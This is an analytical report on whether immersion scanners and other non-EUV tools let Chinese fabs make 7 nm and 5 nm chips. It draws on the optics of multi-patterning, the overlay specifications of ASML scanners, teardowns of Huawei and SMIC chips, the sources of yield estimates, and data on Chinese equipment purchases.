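Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so half of it is roughly the width of a line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water under an immersion scanner's lens raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 depends on the mask, the resist and the way the light strikes the mask. Engineers have lowered it over decades, but they can't get it below 0.25.

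For an immersion scanner the limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. The product page for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the scanner most in dispute, lists a resolution of 38 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27 and a pitch of 76 nm. An EUV scanner, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, has a limit of about 10 nm. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that in practice it prints 13 nm lines in a single exposure. Its finest pitch is therefore 26 nm.

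A fab without EUV can reduce the 76 nm pitch to 38 nm by doubling the pattern, or to 19 nm by quadrupling it. The table compares these limits with the features of actual processes.

| Feature | Pitch | Method needed without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Finest wires, TSMC's 28 nm process | About 90 nm | One exposure |
| Finest wires, TSMC's 20 nm and 16 nm processes | 64 nm | Doubling |
| Finest wires, TSMC's first 7 nm process | 40 nm | Doubling |
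| Fins, 7 nm processes generally | 30–39 nm | Mostly quadrupling |
| Fine wires, 5 nm-class research process | 32 nm | Quadrupling |

WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, gives the range for 7 nm fins and notes that manufacturers had to quadruple the pattern on some layers. The 5 nm figure comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops processes with the main chipmakers. TSMC's 5 nm chips go slightly below 30 nm, still well above the 19 nm that quadrupling can reach.

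So an immersion scanner can produce the line spacing of a 5 nm chip, and optics alone does not limit China to 7 nm. A line spacing of 19 nm is not an absolute limit either. Imec's *EUV lithography* lists an eightfold immersion method among four options for lines less than 20 nm apart. But each step adds work and more ways to ruin the wafer.

### How a fab doubles a pattern

The usual technique is self-aligned double patterning. With the figures above, and somewhat simplified, it goes like this:

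1. A deposition tool lays down two films. The lower one will carry the final pattern, and the upper one will serve as a temporary scaffold. An immersion scanner prints lines in resist on top, 76 nm apart.
2. An etch tool trims these lines to a width of 19 nm and cuts the scaffold film to match, leaving a row of narrow ridges.
3. A deposition tool, often one that adds a single atomic layer at a time, coats everything with a film 19 nm thick. The film covers the tops and sides of the ridges and the floor between them.
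4. An etch tool cuts straight down. It clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing on the sides.
5. Another etch removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls behind, so the wafer now has twice as many lines, 38 nm apart.
6. An etch tool transfers the pattern of the walls into the film below, and a cleaning tool removes the residue.

To quadruple the pattern, the fab uses the walls as a new set of ridges and repeats the last four steps.

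The scanner has made one exposure, while etch tools have worked on the wafer four times. The thickness of a film now sets the width of a line, so the accuracy of the result also depends less on the scanner. If the film in step 3 is 1 nm too thick, the lines are alternately 39 nm and 37 nm apart. Engineers have to measure the wafer between steps to catch such errors before they build up.

A fab without EUV therefore needs more etching, deposition and measurement for each wafer than TSMC now does, and those steps must be more exact. This strengthens the case for restricting the tools for these steps. But doing without EUV also shifts work from scanners, which China can't replace, to etching and deposition, where Khan thought Chinese toolmakers had better prospects.

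Self-aligned patterning produces only long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that start and stop, so the fab has to use the scanner again to print further masks that cut them. Michael Lercel, then a marketing director at ASML, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that at a pitch of 38 nm, doubling gives plain lines, and any other shape takes more exposures than the theoretical number.

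The cuts make a 5 nm process without EUV laborious. For wires 32 nm apart, the immersion-only method in imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* needs one exposure for the lines and three more for the cuts. Imec estimated that replacing those three with one EUV exposure would reduce the cost of a wafer by 20%, as Printed Electronics Now reported in *Imec presents patterning solutions for N5 equivalent metal layers* (2017). A single EUV exposure could also print the entire layer, lines and gaps together, though imec expected difficulty getting the shapes right.

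The same article calls the immersion method "cost-prohibitive", which suggests a saving larger than 20%. The 20% figure is also an estimate for a research process, and imec was developing the EUV alternative on ASML's equipment. The cost per working chip in a Chinese fab depends mostly on how many cuts are misplaced, which the estimate does not cover.

### Overlay and the differences between scanners

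The scanner's overlay determines whether a cut lands in the right place. Suppose the lines are 19 nm wide with 19 nm gaps. A mask that cuts one line must cover it fully without touching its neighbours, so each edge of the cut has to fall inside a gap. At best, that leaves 9.5 nm of room on either side. Halving the pitch again leaves less than 5 nm. Errors in line width and cut size use up part of this room, leaving even less for overlay error.

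Overlay matters even more if the fab divides a dense layer between two masks and prints one set of lines between those of the other, a cheaper alternative to the self-aligned method. The gaps then depend directly on the scanner's overlay. An error of 2.5 nm would make lines that should be 38 nm apart alternately 40.5 nm and 35.5 nm apart.

ASML has improved overlay in successive models of its immersion scanners but has not changed their resolution. The table draws on ASML's product pages, including *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*, and on overlay figures from Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. The NXT:1980Di is one version of the NXT:1980i.

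| Model | Resolution | Overlay on one machine | Wafers an hour | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | 38 nm | 1.6 nm | 275 | Mature fabs, with a licence |
| NXT:2000i | 38 nm | 1.4 nm | 275 | None |
| NXT:2050i | 38 nm | 1.0 nm | 295 | None |
| NXT:2100i | 38 nm | 0.9 nm | 295 | None |

The overlay figures apply when a wafer returns to the same machine and the same one of its two wafer tables. If a different NXT:1980Di prints the next layer, the figure rises from 1.6 nm to 2.5 nm. A Chinese fab can therefore recover some accuracy by using the same scanner for all of a wafer's critical layers, but wafers must then wait for that scanner even when others are free.

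Speed has also improved, and not only in the newest models. A later version of the disputed scanner, which ASML describes in *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, handles 330 wafers an hour, more than any other model in the table. Actual output is lower than these rated speeds. ASML's record for the NXT:2000i is 4,600 wafers in a day, about 70% of what it would produce at its rated 275 an hour.

The legal limit on overlay, 1.5 nm, falls between the NXT:1980i and the NXT:2000i, which differ by only 0.2 nm, about the width of a silicon atom. The class just above that limit in the US rule of October 2023 extends to 2.4 nm, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023).

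Even the 1.6 nm figure is open to question. When ASML (2015) announced the first shipment of the NXT:1980Di, it reported an overlay of 1.2 nm on a single table. The difference is probably that ASML demonstrated 1.2 nm but guarantees only 1.6 nm. The machine would be restricted if the rule were applied to the demonstrated figure.

Owners can also improve a scanner after delivery. ASML designed the NXT:2000i so that customers could upgrade earlier models towards it. Governments have tried to prevent such upgrades. According to Tom's Hardware, the current rules forbid ASML from improving the overlay of machines installed in China, or raising their output by more than 1%. Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, say that in December 2024 the US restricted software for adapting scanners to multi-patterning, but that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own.

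A fab that could buy only the older scanner, the NXT:1980i, would have a worse yield at 5 nm, perhaps a ruinous one, but no particular node is out of its reach. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes the NXT:1980i as able to reach 7 nm, and the NXT:2000i and its successors as able to work at 5 nm and sometimes 3 nm, though probably with reduced yields. The optics don't support such a clean division, since all the models print the same lines. The newer scanners' better overlay mainly means that more chips survive each additional exposure.

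ASML's marketing supports the view that the older model is an advanced tool. The company sells the NXT:1980Di for "volume production at advanced nodes" and says it meets the requirements of multiple patterning. It recommends the NXT:1980Fi for a more modest role, patterning layers just above the most sensitive ones in both advanced and mature chips. That role fits customers who have EUV for the hardest layers, but a fab in China has to use its immersion scanners for those layers too.

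### Exposure counts, and TSMC's first 7 nm process

ASML put the number of lithography steps for a 7 nm chip at 34 with immersion scanners and 9 with EUV, as Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reported before any such chip was in production. Journalists still repeat these figures, but Fedasiuk and Torres put the total at more than 80 steps, so ASML's figures presumably cover only the critical layers that EUV could take over. If so, EUV would reduce the total from about 80 steps to about 55, a substantial reduction but much smaller than the fourfold difference between ASML's figures. ASML also had an interest in a high count for immersion, since it was trying to sell EUV scanners at the time.

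Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion scanners per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They say only a dozen or so critical layers need double or quadruple patterning. The remaining layers take the same single exposure in either fab, and immersion scanners print many of them even in the most modern factories. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC still does most patterning steps for its 3 nm chips on immersion machines.

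The best evidence that the method works commercially is TSMC's first 7 nm process, known as N7. In April 2015, Mark Liu, then one of TSMC's two chief executives, told investors that the company planned to make both 10 nm and 7 nm chips on immersion tools "with innovative multiple patterning techniques" (*Q1 2015 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2015). TSMC had two EUV scanners for development, each averaging a few hundred wafers a day, while ASML's new immersion scanner that year could process 275 an hour.

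TSMC began volume production of N7 in April 2018, using only deep ultraviolet light, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. By the first quarter of 2019, the process brought in 22% of the company's revenue. TSMC says in *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity* that no earlier process had increased its output or reduced its defects so quickly. The company first used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the follow-up process, N7+, initially on four non-critical layers. AnandTech's *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* reported that TSMC still kept its existing scanners in use.

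TSMC must have started N7 production with the NXT:1980Di or an older scanner, because Raaijmakers places the introduction of the NXT:2000i around 2019, after N7 had entered volume production. The NXT:1980Di, which Chinese mature fabs can still order, was therefore good enough to launch the world's leading chip process less than nine years ago, at a yield that customers such as Apple would pay for.

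TSMC's N7 process disproves the claim that older immersion scanners can't make advanced chips at a useful cost. But TSMC had the best American etch, deposition and inspection tools, engineers from every supplier on site, and years of practice with double patterning at 20 nm and 16 nm. SMIC, which has since followed the same route, has lost part of that support. N7 shows what the scanners can do in an otherwise unrestricted fab, but we can't infer from it how many good wafers a restricted fab can make, or whether the scanners in China's 28 nm fabs do any advanced work.

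There is no equivalent commercial precedent for making 5 nm chips with immersion scanners alone, because TSMC used EUV for that process from the start. Semiconductor Engineering, in *Multi-Patterning Issues At 7nm, 5nm*, attributed the growing difficulty of multi-patterning to differences between masks, alignment problems and the physical limits of immersion. All of these get worse with more exposures per layer.

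### Which other tools carry over between generations

Chipmakers save a great deal when they can reuse old etching, deposition, cleaning, implanting and inspection machines for a new process, because most of their spending on wafer-making equipment goes to these kinds of machines. Scanners account for only about 22% of that spending, Patel (2022) estimates in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, though he notes that ASML's own figures imply closer to 30%.

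In 2015, TSMC converted some of its 20 nm tools to make 16 nm chips. It cut its planned investment for the year by $1 billion without reducing the capacity it meant to build. Its finance chief, Lora Ho, said one reason was that customers were moving to 16 nm sooner than expected, so the company could convert more of its 20 nm tools. The 20 nm process had flat transistors, while the 16 nm process had fins. Of the two, only the 16 nm process would count as advanced production under later US rules, so tools from a non-advanced process had been converted for an advanced one.

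The share of equipment that carried over is harder to establish. The figure in circulation is 90%, which benb and other participants in *Samsung Fab Equipment Overlap for 28nm and 14nm?*, a discussion on the industry forum SemiWiki, attributed to TSMC. They guessed that the other 10% consisted of scanners for the most critical layers, measuring equipment and ion implanters. One suspected that TSMC had not reused that much and meant the figure to show how well it understood the process. An anonymous forum is weak evidence, and the case is also favourable to reuse, because TSMC had kept the wiring of its 20 nm process and changed mainly the transistors.

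The step from 10 nm to 7 nm was similar. Liu said in 2015 that the 7 nm process would use most of the 10 nm tools, and Patel reports that TSMC soon wound down 10 nm production and converted the capacity to 7 nm without EUV. In both cases the tools were reused for the next generation. A Chinese company converting a 28 nm line to 7 nm would be moving up several generations at once, and would presumably have to replace a larger share of its tools.

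It would also get fewer wafers from the tools it kept. A 7 nm chip needs nearly twice as many masks as a 28 nm chip, so each machine has to handle each wafer more often. Patel estimates that the number of process steps grew again, by 35% to 45%, between 5 nm and 3 nm. Advanced production therefore needs more node-agnostic tools as well as a few special ones, so the supply of node-agnostic tools could matter.

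US rules already divide the tools roughly this way. The House Select Committee on the CCP counts more than three dozen tools used only in advanced production, which the US restricts throughout China. Two other entries in the control list, 3B993 and 3B994, cover node-agnostic tools that officials consider chokepoints, and the US restricts these only at particular fabs. Some types of tool fit this division much better than others.

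Etch tools vary in how specific they are to advanced chips. A fab can use the same plasma etcher to cut coarse wiring for a 28 nm or a 7 nm chip. Atomic layer etching, which removes material a few atoms deep at a time, is slow, so it is worth using mostly for advanced transistors. The most specialised machines dissolve one material from between stacked sheets of another. Chips need this step only once their transistors switch from fins to sheets, at about 3 nm, so denying China those machines limits its future production without affecting its 7 nm lines.

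Deposition follows a similar pattern, except that a tool a 28 nm fab needs for its transistors can also help another fab print finer lines. Tools that add a single atomic layer at a time became standard in logic chips when manufacturers changed the material of the transistor gate, at 28 nm or somewhat earlier. The same type of machine makes the thin walls used in double patterning. Equipment for cobalt contacts is much closer to being exclusive to advanced chips.

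Ion implanters, annealing furnaces and cleaning machines are the clearest examples of tools that can be used at any node. They treat all or large areas of the wafer's surface and don't draw the pattern. Implanting did have to change for transistors with fins, because the atoms have to enter upright walls. Tracks, the machines beside each scanner that coat wafers with resist, have to match the scanner's type of light. Khan suggested that Japan, which makes most of these machines, could restrict tracks for immersion and EUV scanners along with the scanners themselves.

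An inspection tool that works in an advanced fab also works in a mature one, but a tool that suits a mature fab often isn't sensitive enough for an advanced one. An instrument that reliably finds particles 40 nm across is useful in a 28 nm fab but misses many of the defects that ruin a 7 nm chip. Mature fabs have little reason to pay for the more sensitive model, so when a company that claims to make only mature chips orders one, that deserves a closer look than an order for another cleaning machine.

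Many tools can be used to make both mature and advanced chips. Nearly all the tools in an advanced fab could make mature chips, but a much smaller share of a mature fab's existing tools could make advanced ones, especially if those tools are old.

### How well wafer size identifies advanced tools

The House Select Committee on the CCP has proposed a ban on all 300 mm tools, which would avoid this sorting. The committee is right that the rule would be "virtually impossible to design around". A manufacturer can adjust a scanner's specified overlay to fall just outside a limit, but an advanced fab has no use for a machine that can't hold a 300 mm wafer.

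The rule also misses very little, since no advanced line runs on 200 mm wafers. But the committee acknowledges that it would miss some of the tools in entry 3B993, and recommends restricting those too, without saying which they are. A rule based on wafer size would obviously miss machines that never handle a whole wafer, such as those for making or checking masks.

However, the test is a poor way to tell advanced tools from mature ones. A ban based on it would affect the fabs at 90 nm and below that McGuire mentioned, and even older processes too. In 2015 Liu told investors that TSMC was moving production of power-management chips for phone chargers, made at 180 nm and 130 nm, from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. Chips like these need none of the precision that distinguishes an advanced line. Manufacturers choose the larger wafer because it holds more than twice as many chips and costs much less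 than twice as much to process.

The ban would cover an etcher designed for such a power-chip line as well as an etcher for 7 nm transistors. Only some of the equipment on that line could do a coarse layer in an advanced fab. The committee would allow exceptions only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in substantial quantity, so exceptions depend on Chinese supply, not on what the machine can do. The 300 mm rule is in effect a ban on equipment for most new chip factories. A machine must handle 300 mm wafers to do advanced work, but handling them is poor evidence that it can do that work.

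Apart from machines for 200 mm wafers, few tools are useful only for making mature chips. Those machines include many of the scanners that still use 365 nm light. A 300 mm version of the same scanner can print the thick upper layers of an advanced chip, so it is useful for both mature and advanced chips even though its technology dates from the 1990s.

### Tools for high-bandwidth memory

In making HBM, the stacked memory in AI accelerators, tools that work at larger scales can matter at least as much as finer ones. The fab first makes DRAM chips. It then etches vertical holes through them, lines the holes and fills them with copper, grinds each wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, and stacks and bonds the chips.

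The DRAM itself depends on immersion scanners much as a 7 nm processor does. The US threshold of 2022, a half-pitch of 18 nm, corresponds to a pitch of 36 nm, slightly finer than doubling can produce. Memory suits self-aligned patterning well because most of the chip is long, regular rows of identical cells, which need fewer awkward cuts than logic. Memory can also be made without EUV, as the American company Micron did with the DRAM for its HBM3E stacks, which Nvidia began using in 2024.

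Overlay, the alignment between successive layers of a chip, also limits memory makers. Raaijmakers reports that ASML's memory customers had asked for better overlay between layers printed on the same immersion scanner, and ASML sells the NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i for advanced DRAM as well as logic. A ban on older immersion scanners would therefore affect both the logic and memory chips in an accelerator.

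The later steps involve much larger features. The holes through an HBM chip, called through-silicon vias, are a few micrometres wide, roughly a hundred times as wide as the finest line an immersion scanner can print. Makers of image sensors and motion sensors etch holes of similar size in chips that aren't considered advanced. An etcher for these holes is a mature tool by any test based on nodes, but a fab can't turn its DRAM into HBM without one. It therefore made sense for the original MATCH Act to name deposition and etch equipment for through-silicon vias regardless of performance.

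The machines that stack and bond the chips in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fit the usual categories of node and wafer size even less well. They need to place each chip to within a few micrometres or better and join it without cracking or warping it, and a node number doesn't describe how well they do this. Because they pick up individual chips, a rule about 300 mm wafers might not cover all of them. A government that wants to limit China's supply of HBM therefore has to identify these tools by what they do.

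## What chips made in China reveal

TSMC used immersion scanners for its first 7 nm process, in a fab that had every other advantage. To learn what Chinese fabs have done with these scanners under export controls, laboratories buy products containing Chinese processors and cut the processors open. SMIC has published no roadmap for its most advanced processes, which analysts call N+1, N+2 and N+3, so these examinations are the main public evidence about them. Most come from TechInsights, a Canadian company that had almost no competition in this work for decades, and more recently from SemiAnalysis, which has built its own laboratory in Oregon.

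### How an analyst identifies a process

The analyst removes the chip from its package and photographs it from above. The photograph shows the size of the die and the layout of its parts, and small details can reveal the manufacturer. A technician then cuts slices thin enough for an electron microscope's beam to pass through. Each cut shows only every other layer of wiring clearly, so the technician makes one across the transistors' fins and another, at right angles, across their gates.

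The most useful measurements are pitches, the repeating distances from one fin to the next, one gate to the next, and one wire to the next in each metal layer. Analysts also measure the height of the standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that designers assemble into logic. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, so cell height and gate pitch largely determine how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. To compare manufacturers, analysts calculate this density for a fixed mix of two common cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%.

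Pitches also give clues to the patterning method. Without EUV, a pitch below about 38 nm means that the fab did more than double the pattern. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found a wire pitch of 32.5 nm in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The wires' widths alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm, the sort of unevenness that quadrupling leaves. The fins were harder to explain because some of the gaps between them in the processor cores alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which fitted more than one patterning scheme. The SemiAnalysis team then measured the chip's memory cells and found a scheme that fitted both areas, in which lines are printed 128 nm apart and quadrupled to give a 32 nm pitch.

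### A bitcoin miner, then a phone

The first Chinese 7 nm chip to reach a laboratory came from a bitcoin-mining machine. TechInsights announced the discovery in 2022 in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. According to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, the chip measured only 19.3 mm², and its seller, MinerVa, said production had begun in July 2021.

Engineers disagreed about whether SMIC's N+1 process should be called 7 nm. Jones (2022) gave the arguments for both sides in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*. The fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10 nm process, and the gate pitch and main metal pitch were the same. But SMIC had reduced the height of its cells to six wiring tracks, against 8.25 in TSMC's 10 nm process, and had narrowed the isolating gaps between neighbouring cells. These changes brought the density to 89 million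 transistors per square millimetre, very close to that of TSMC's first 7 nm process, and Jones accepted the label. Clarke reported in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights also relied on cell size when it classified the process as 7 nm.

TSMC had begun volume production at 7 nm in April 2018, so SMIC was a little over three years behind. By TechInsights' count, SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, while the equivalent step took TSMC three years and Samsung five. But a mining chip is an easy first product, because it tolerates more variation between transistors than most processors do. TechInsights wrote only that the process might lead to a "true 7nm process" with dense memory cells.

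Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, released around the start of September 2023, contained a much more demanding chip, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights measured the chip at 107 mm² and found features finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of 5 nm processes. The gate, fin and metal pitches matched 7 nm, and TechInsights identified the process as SMIC's N+2. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process without EUV that TechInsights had found capable of supporting a full system-on-chip, including memory.

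TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 chip at 5 nm in 2020, before US rules ended that supply. The chip in Huawei's 2023 phone used a process one generation older. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that China was about five years behind in advanced logic.

Huawei then stayed on N+2 for two years. The Kirin X90 processor in the laptop it launched in May 2025 was rumoured to be a 5 nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that it was still made on N+2. TechInsights expected SMIC to fall at least three generations behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel as they introduced 2 nm processes.

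### N+3 and the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro

SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, identified it in the Kirin 9030 chip and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), also from TechInsights, described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm class. The earlier finding is based on measured dimensions, and Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of June 2026 support it.

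| | SMIC N+1 | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip examined | Bitcoin miner, 2022 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | For comparison |
| Gate pitch | Same as TSMC's 10 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | Six tracks | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Finest metal pitch | Not public | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 89 | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |
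| Years behind TSMC at similar density | About 3 | About 5 | About 5 | |

The N+2 pitches and density are calculated from the reductions Ahmad and Wagner report between N+2 and N+3. TSMC began volume production on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process, in 2020.

SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, from 2020, even though TSMC uses EUV for N6 and SMIC has no EUV machines. SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC needs only double patterning. N+3 is still about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, also from 2020, and no published examination has found a Chinese chip that matches TSMC's 5 nm process.

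Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's transistor density 38% below that of Intel's densest cells. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives a density 10% higher than Intel's, but that figure is based only on the spacing of N+3's finest wires, which are short ones inside each cell. Ahmad and Wagner, the source of the comparison, found that these wires are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's newest processors.

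Density also doesn't measure power consumption, where Huawei is further behind. At about 4.5 watts, a core of Apple's M1 from 2020 does 57% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core. Apple's core does 35% more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and its clock speed is about 16% higher. Only the difference in clock speed looks like a direct effect of the manufacturing process, though a denser process also lets designers build larger cores.

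Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026 and gets its extra transistors from stacking two dies. Huawei says this raised transistor density from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre without a finer node (TechNode, 2026). These figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table. Huawei gives 155 million for the same Kirin 9030 generation that Ahmad and Wagner put at 113 million, and its figure for the stacked chip counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one.

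Photographs of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro that the firm Kurnal Insights published on 30 September show two dies of about 121 mm² each, one mainly for logic and one for memory, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Together they use about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. An online analyst thought the logic die was made with the N+3 process and the memory die with N+2, but photographs from above are weaker evidence than measured cross-sections. The article also cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that the new chip reduced Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. If so, Huawei has narrowed the gap in finished phones without a matching advance in SMIC's process.

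Stacking needs other tools, and the controls may have influenced which ones Huawei chose. B.W. Yang of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University told TechSoda that Huawei bonds whole wafers together because the equipment, from Austria's EV Group, is easier to buy than machines that place single dies on a wafer. The two dies are the same size, which fits that account. But a fab that bonds whole wafers can't discard bad dies first. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only about 64% of the stacks will.

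### What a cross-section leaves open

Laboratory analysis of a chip can't identify the machines that made it. Jason Abt of TechInsights said of the bitcoin chip that his company's analysis shows structures, materials and dimensions, but that there is "no way to specifically identify" the tools behind them (Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*). Another TechInsights page is titled *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. That title goes much further than Abt's statement, and the text beneath it refers only to the most advanced equipment.

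A chip taken from a phone gives little indication of which of the disputed scanners made it, because the NXT:1980i and the newer NXT:2000i differ mainly in the share of chips that work, and a laboratory that buys a phone gets only a working chip. Ahmad and Wagner wouldn't even attribute individual layers of TSMC's chip to EUV from their cross-sections, which distinguish double from quadruple patterning but don't show the wavelength of light used.

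It is just as hard to tell when the tools were bought. SMIC was making the bitcoin chip in July 2021, when ASML could still sell it any immersion scanner. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that almost all the equipment for SMIC's 14 nm process would also work at 7 nm, so much of the first 7 nm line could have been machines bought for 14 nm. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* attributes N+3 to equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. That may be right, but examining the chip couldn't confirm it, and the Netherlands didn't restrict the NXT:2000i until September 2023.

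A teardown also cannot show how many chips SMIC makes. A phone on general sale is evidence that SMIC has moved beyond a laboratory demonstration, but the phone would look the same inside whether the fab processed a few thousand wafers a month or tens of thousands.

### Where the yield and cost figures come from

For SMIC's 5 nm process, Fedasiuk and Torres cite costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%. Neither figure comes from a teardown.

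In February 2024, three people close to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC was charging 40–50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. The same article says the newspaper put SMIC's 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. The 40–50% was a difference in price, and SMIC had no known 5 nm product on the market at the time. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) reported that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, at a third of the yield. Wccftech traces that estimate to the South Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, by way of an online tipster. The 2025 numbers are so close to the 2024 ones that they may be the same claim repeated, with price changed to cost.

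The 20% yield probably comes from a November 2024 Reuters report on Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) summarises that report and gives 50% for the older Ascend 910B. SMIC makes the 910C with its 7 nm N+2 process, so the figure doesn't directly measure 5 nm yield. It is also out of date. According to DIGITIMES, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the 910C's yield was nearly 40%, with a target of 60%, and that the production line had become profitable for the first time.

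| Reported | Yield | Chip or process | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Less than a third of TSMC's | 7 nm | Financial Times |
| February 2024 | 50%, and 30–40% | 7 nm, and 5 nm | Engineers cited by Asia Times |
| November 2024 | 20% | Ascend 910C (7 nm) | Reuters |
| November 2024 | 50% | Ascend 910B (7 nm) | Press reports |
| February 2025 | Nearly 40% | Ascend 910C (7 nm) | Financial Times |
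| March 2025 | A third of TSMC's | 5 nm | Kiwoom Securities |

None of these sources had published test data from the fab. The figures also mean little without the size of the chip, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

If defects are random, a defect rate that gives a 600 mm² AI die a yield of 20% would give a 120 mm² phone processor about 72% and a chip the size of the bitcoin miner's 95%. Real fabs also have faults that aren't random, but the effect of die size shows why SMIC could sell phone chips while struggling with AI processors. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC gave relatively little of its capacity to Ascend chips because smaller phone processors made better business sense.

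The cost of a working chip also depends on both wafer price and yield. If a wafer costs 50% more and contains a third as many good chips, each working chip costs four and a half times as much. If the 40–50% premium is per wafer, it would greatly understate how much more Huawei pays for each working chip. If the premium is per working chip, SMIC or the Chinese state is presumably absorbing most of the loss from low yield.

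### Whether denying EUV was enough

The bitcoin chip is the clearest test of that claim because of its date. In July 2021, China had no EUV scanners, but the broad restrictions on other equipment were still more than a year away. SMIC, then subject to the narrow "uniquely required" rule, still made a 7 nm chip. Denying China EUV scanners was therefore not enough to keep it from making any advanced chips.

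The teardowns support the opposite reading, that SMIC got stuck at 7 nm, only for the two years between the Mate 60 Pro and the Mate 80. N+3 has since ended the standstill. In 2022 SemiAnalysis thought SMIC probably couldn't go beyond 7 nm without EUV, and Gao and Wu (2024) reported in *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* that Huawei was having trouble making more powerful chips. Jones thought in 2022 that SMIC might reach a second-generation 7 nm or even a 6 nm process in 2023. By Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, it did so about two years late.

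SMIC's progress has slowed rather than stalled. Its density rose by 27% in the roughly four years from N+1 to N+3, while TSMC's rose by about half in the two years from its first 7 nm process to 5 nm. The EUV ban can't account for all of that delay, because from October 2022 SMIC also lost access to other American tools and to the engineers who maintained them. If those losses caused much of the delay, the slow progress is an argument for controls beyond EUV.

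The lag also matters less if other Chinese chipmakers can use a process that already works. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction. More fabs could then make 7 nm chips even if SMIC never developed a better process.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with a further step, N+4. In their projection, SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on one more metal layer, or on two more if it kept the same cell layout. It would then depend more heavily on etching and deposition tools, and probably on immersion scanners, all of which a ban limited to EUV leaves on sale.

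## What China bought and where the tools went

Chinese chipmakers have bought such tools in very large quantities. The fullest account comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which spent eleven months collecting sales data from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. These companies supply an estimated 80–85% of the world market. The committee's findings, published in October 2025, cover the companies' fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first months of 2025.

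Customers in China paid the five companies $38 billion for equipment and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. Chinese state-owned firms paid 69% of the $38 billion.

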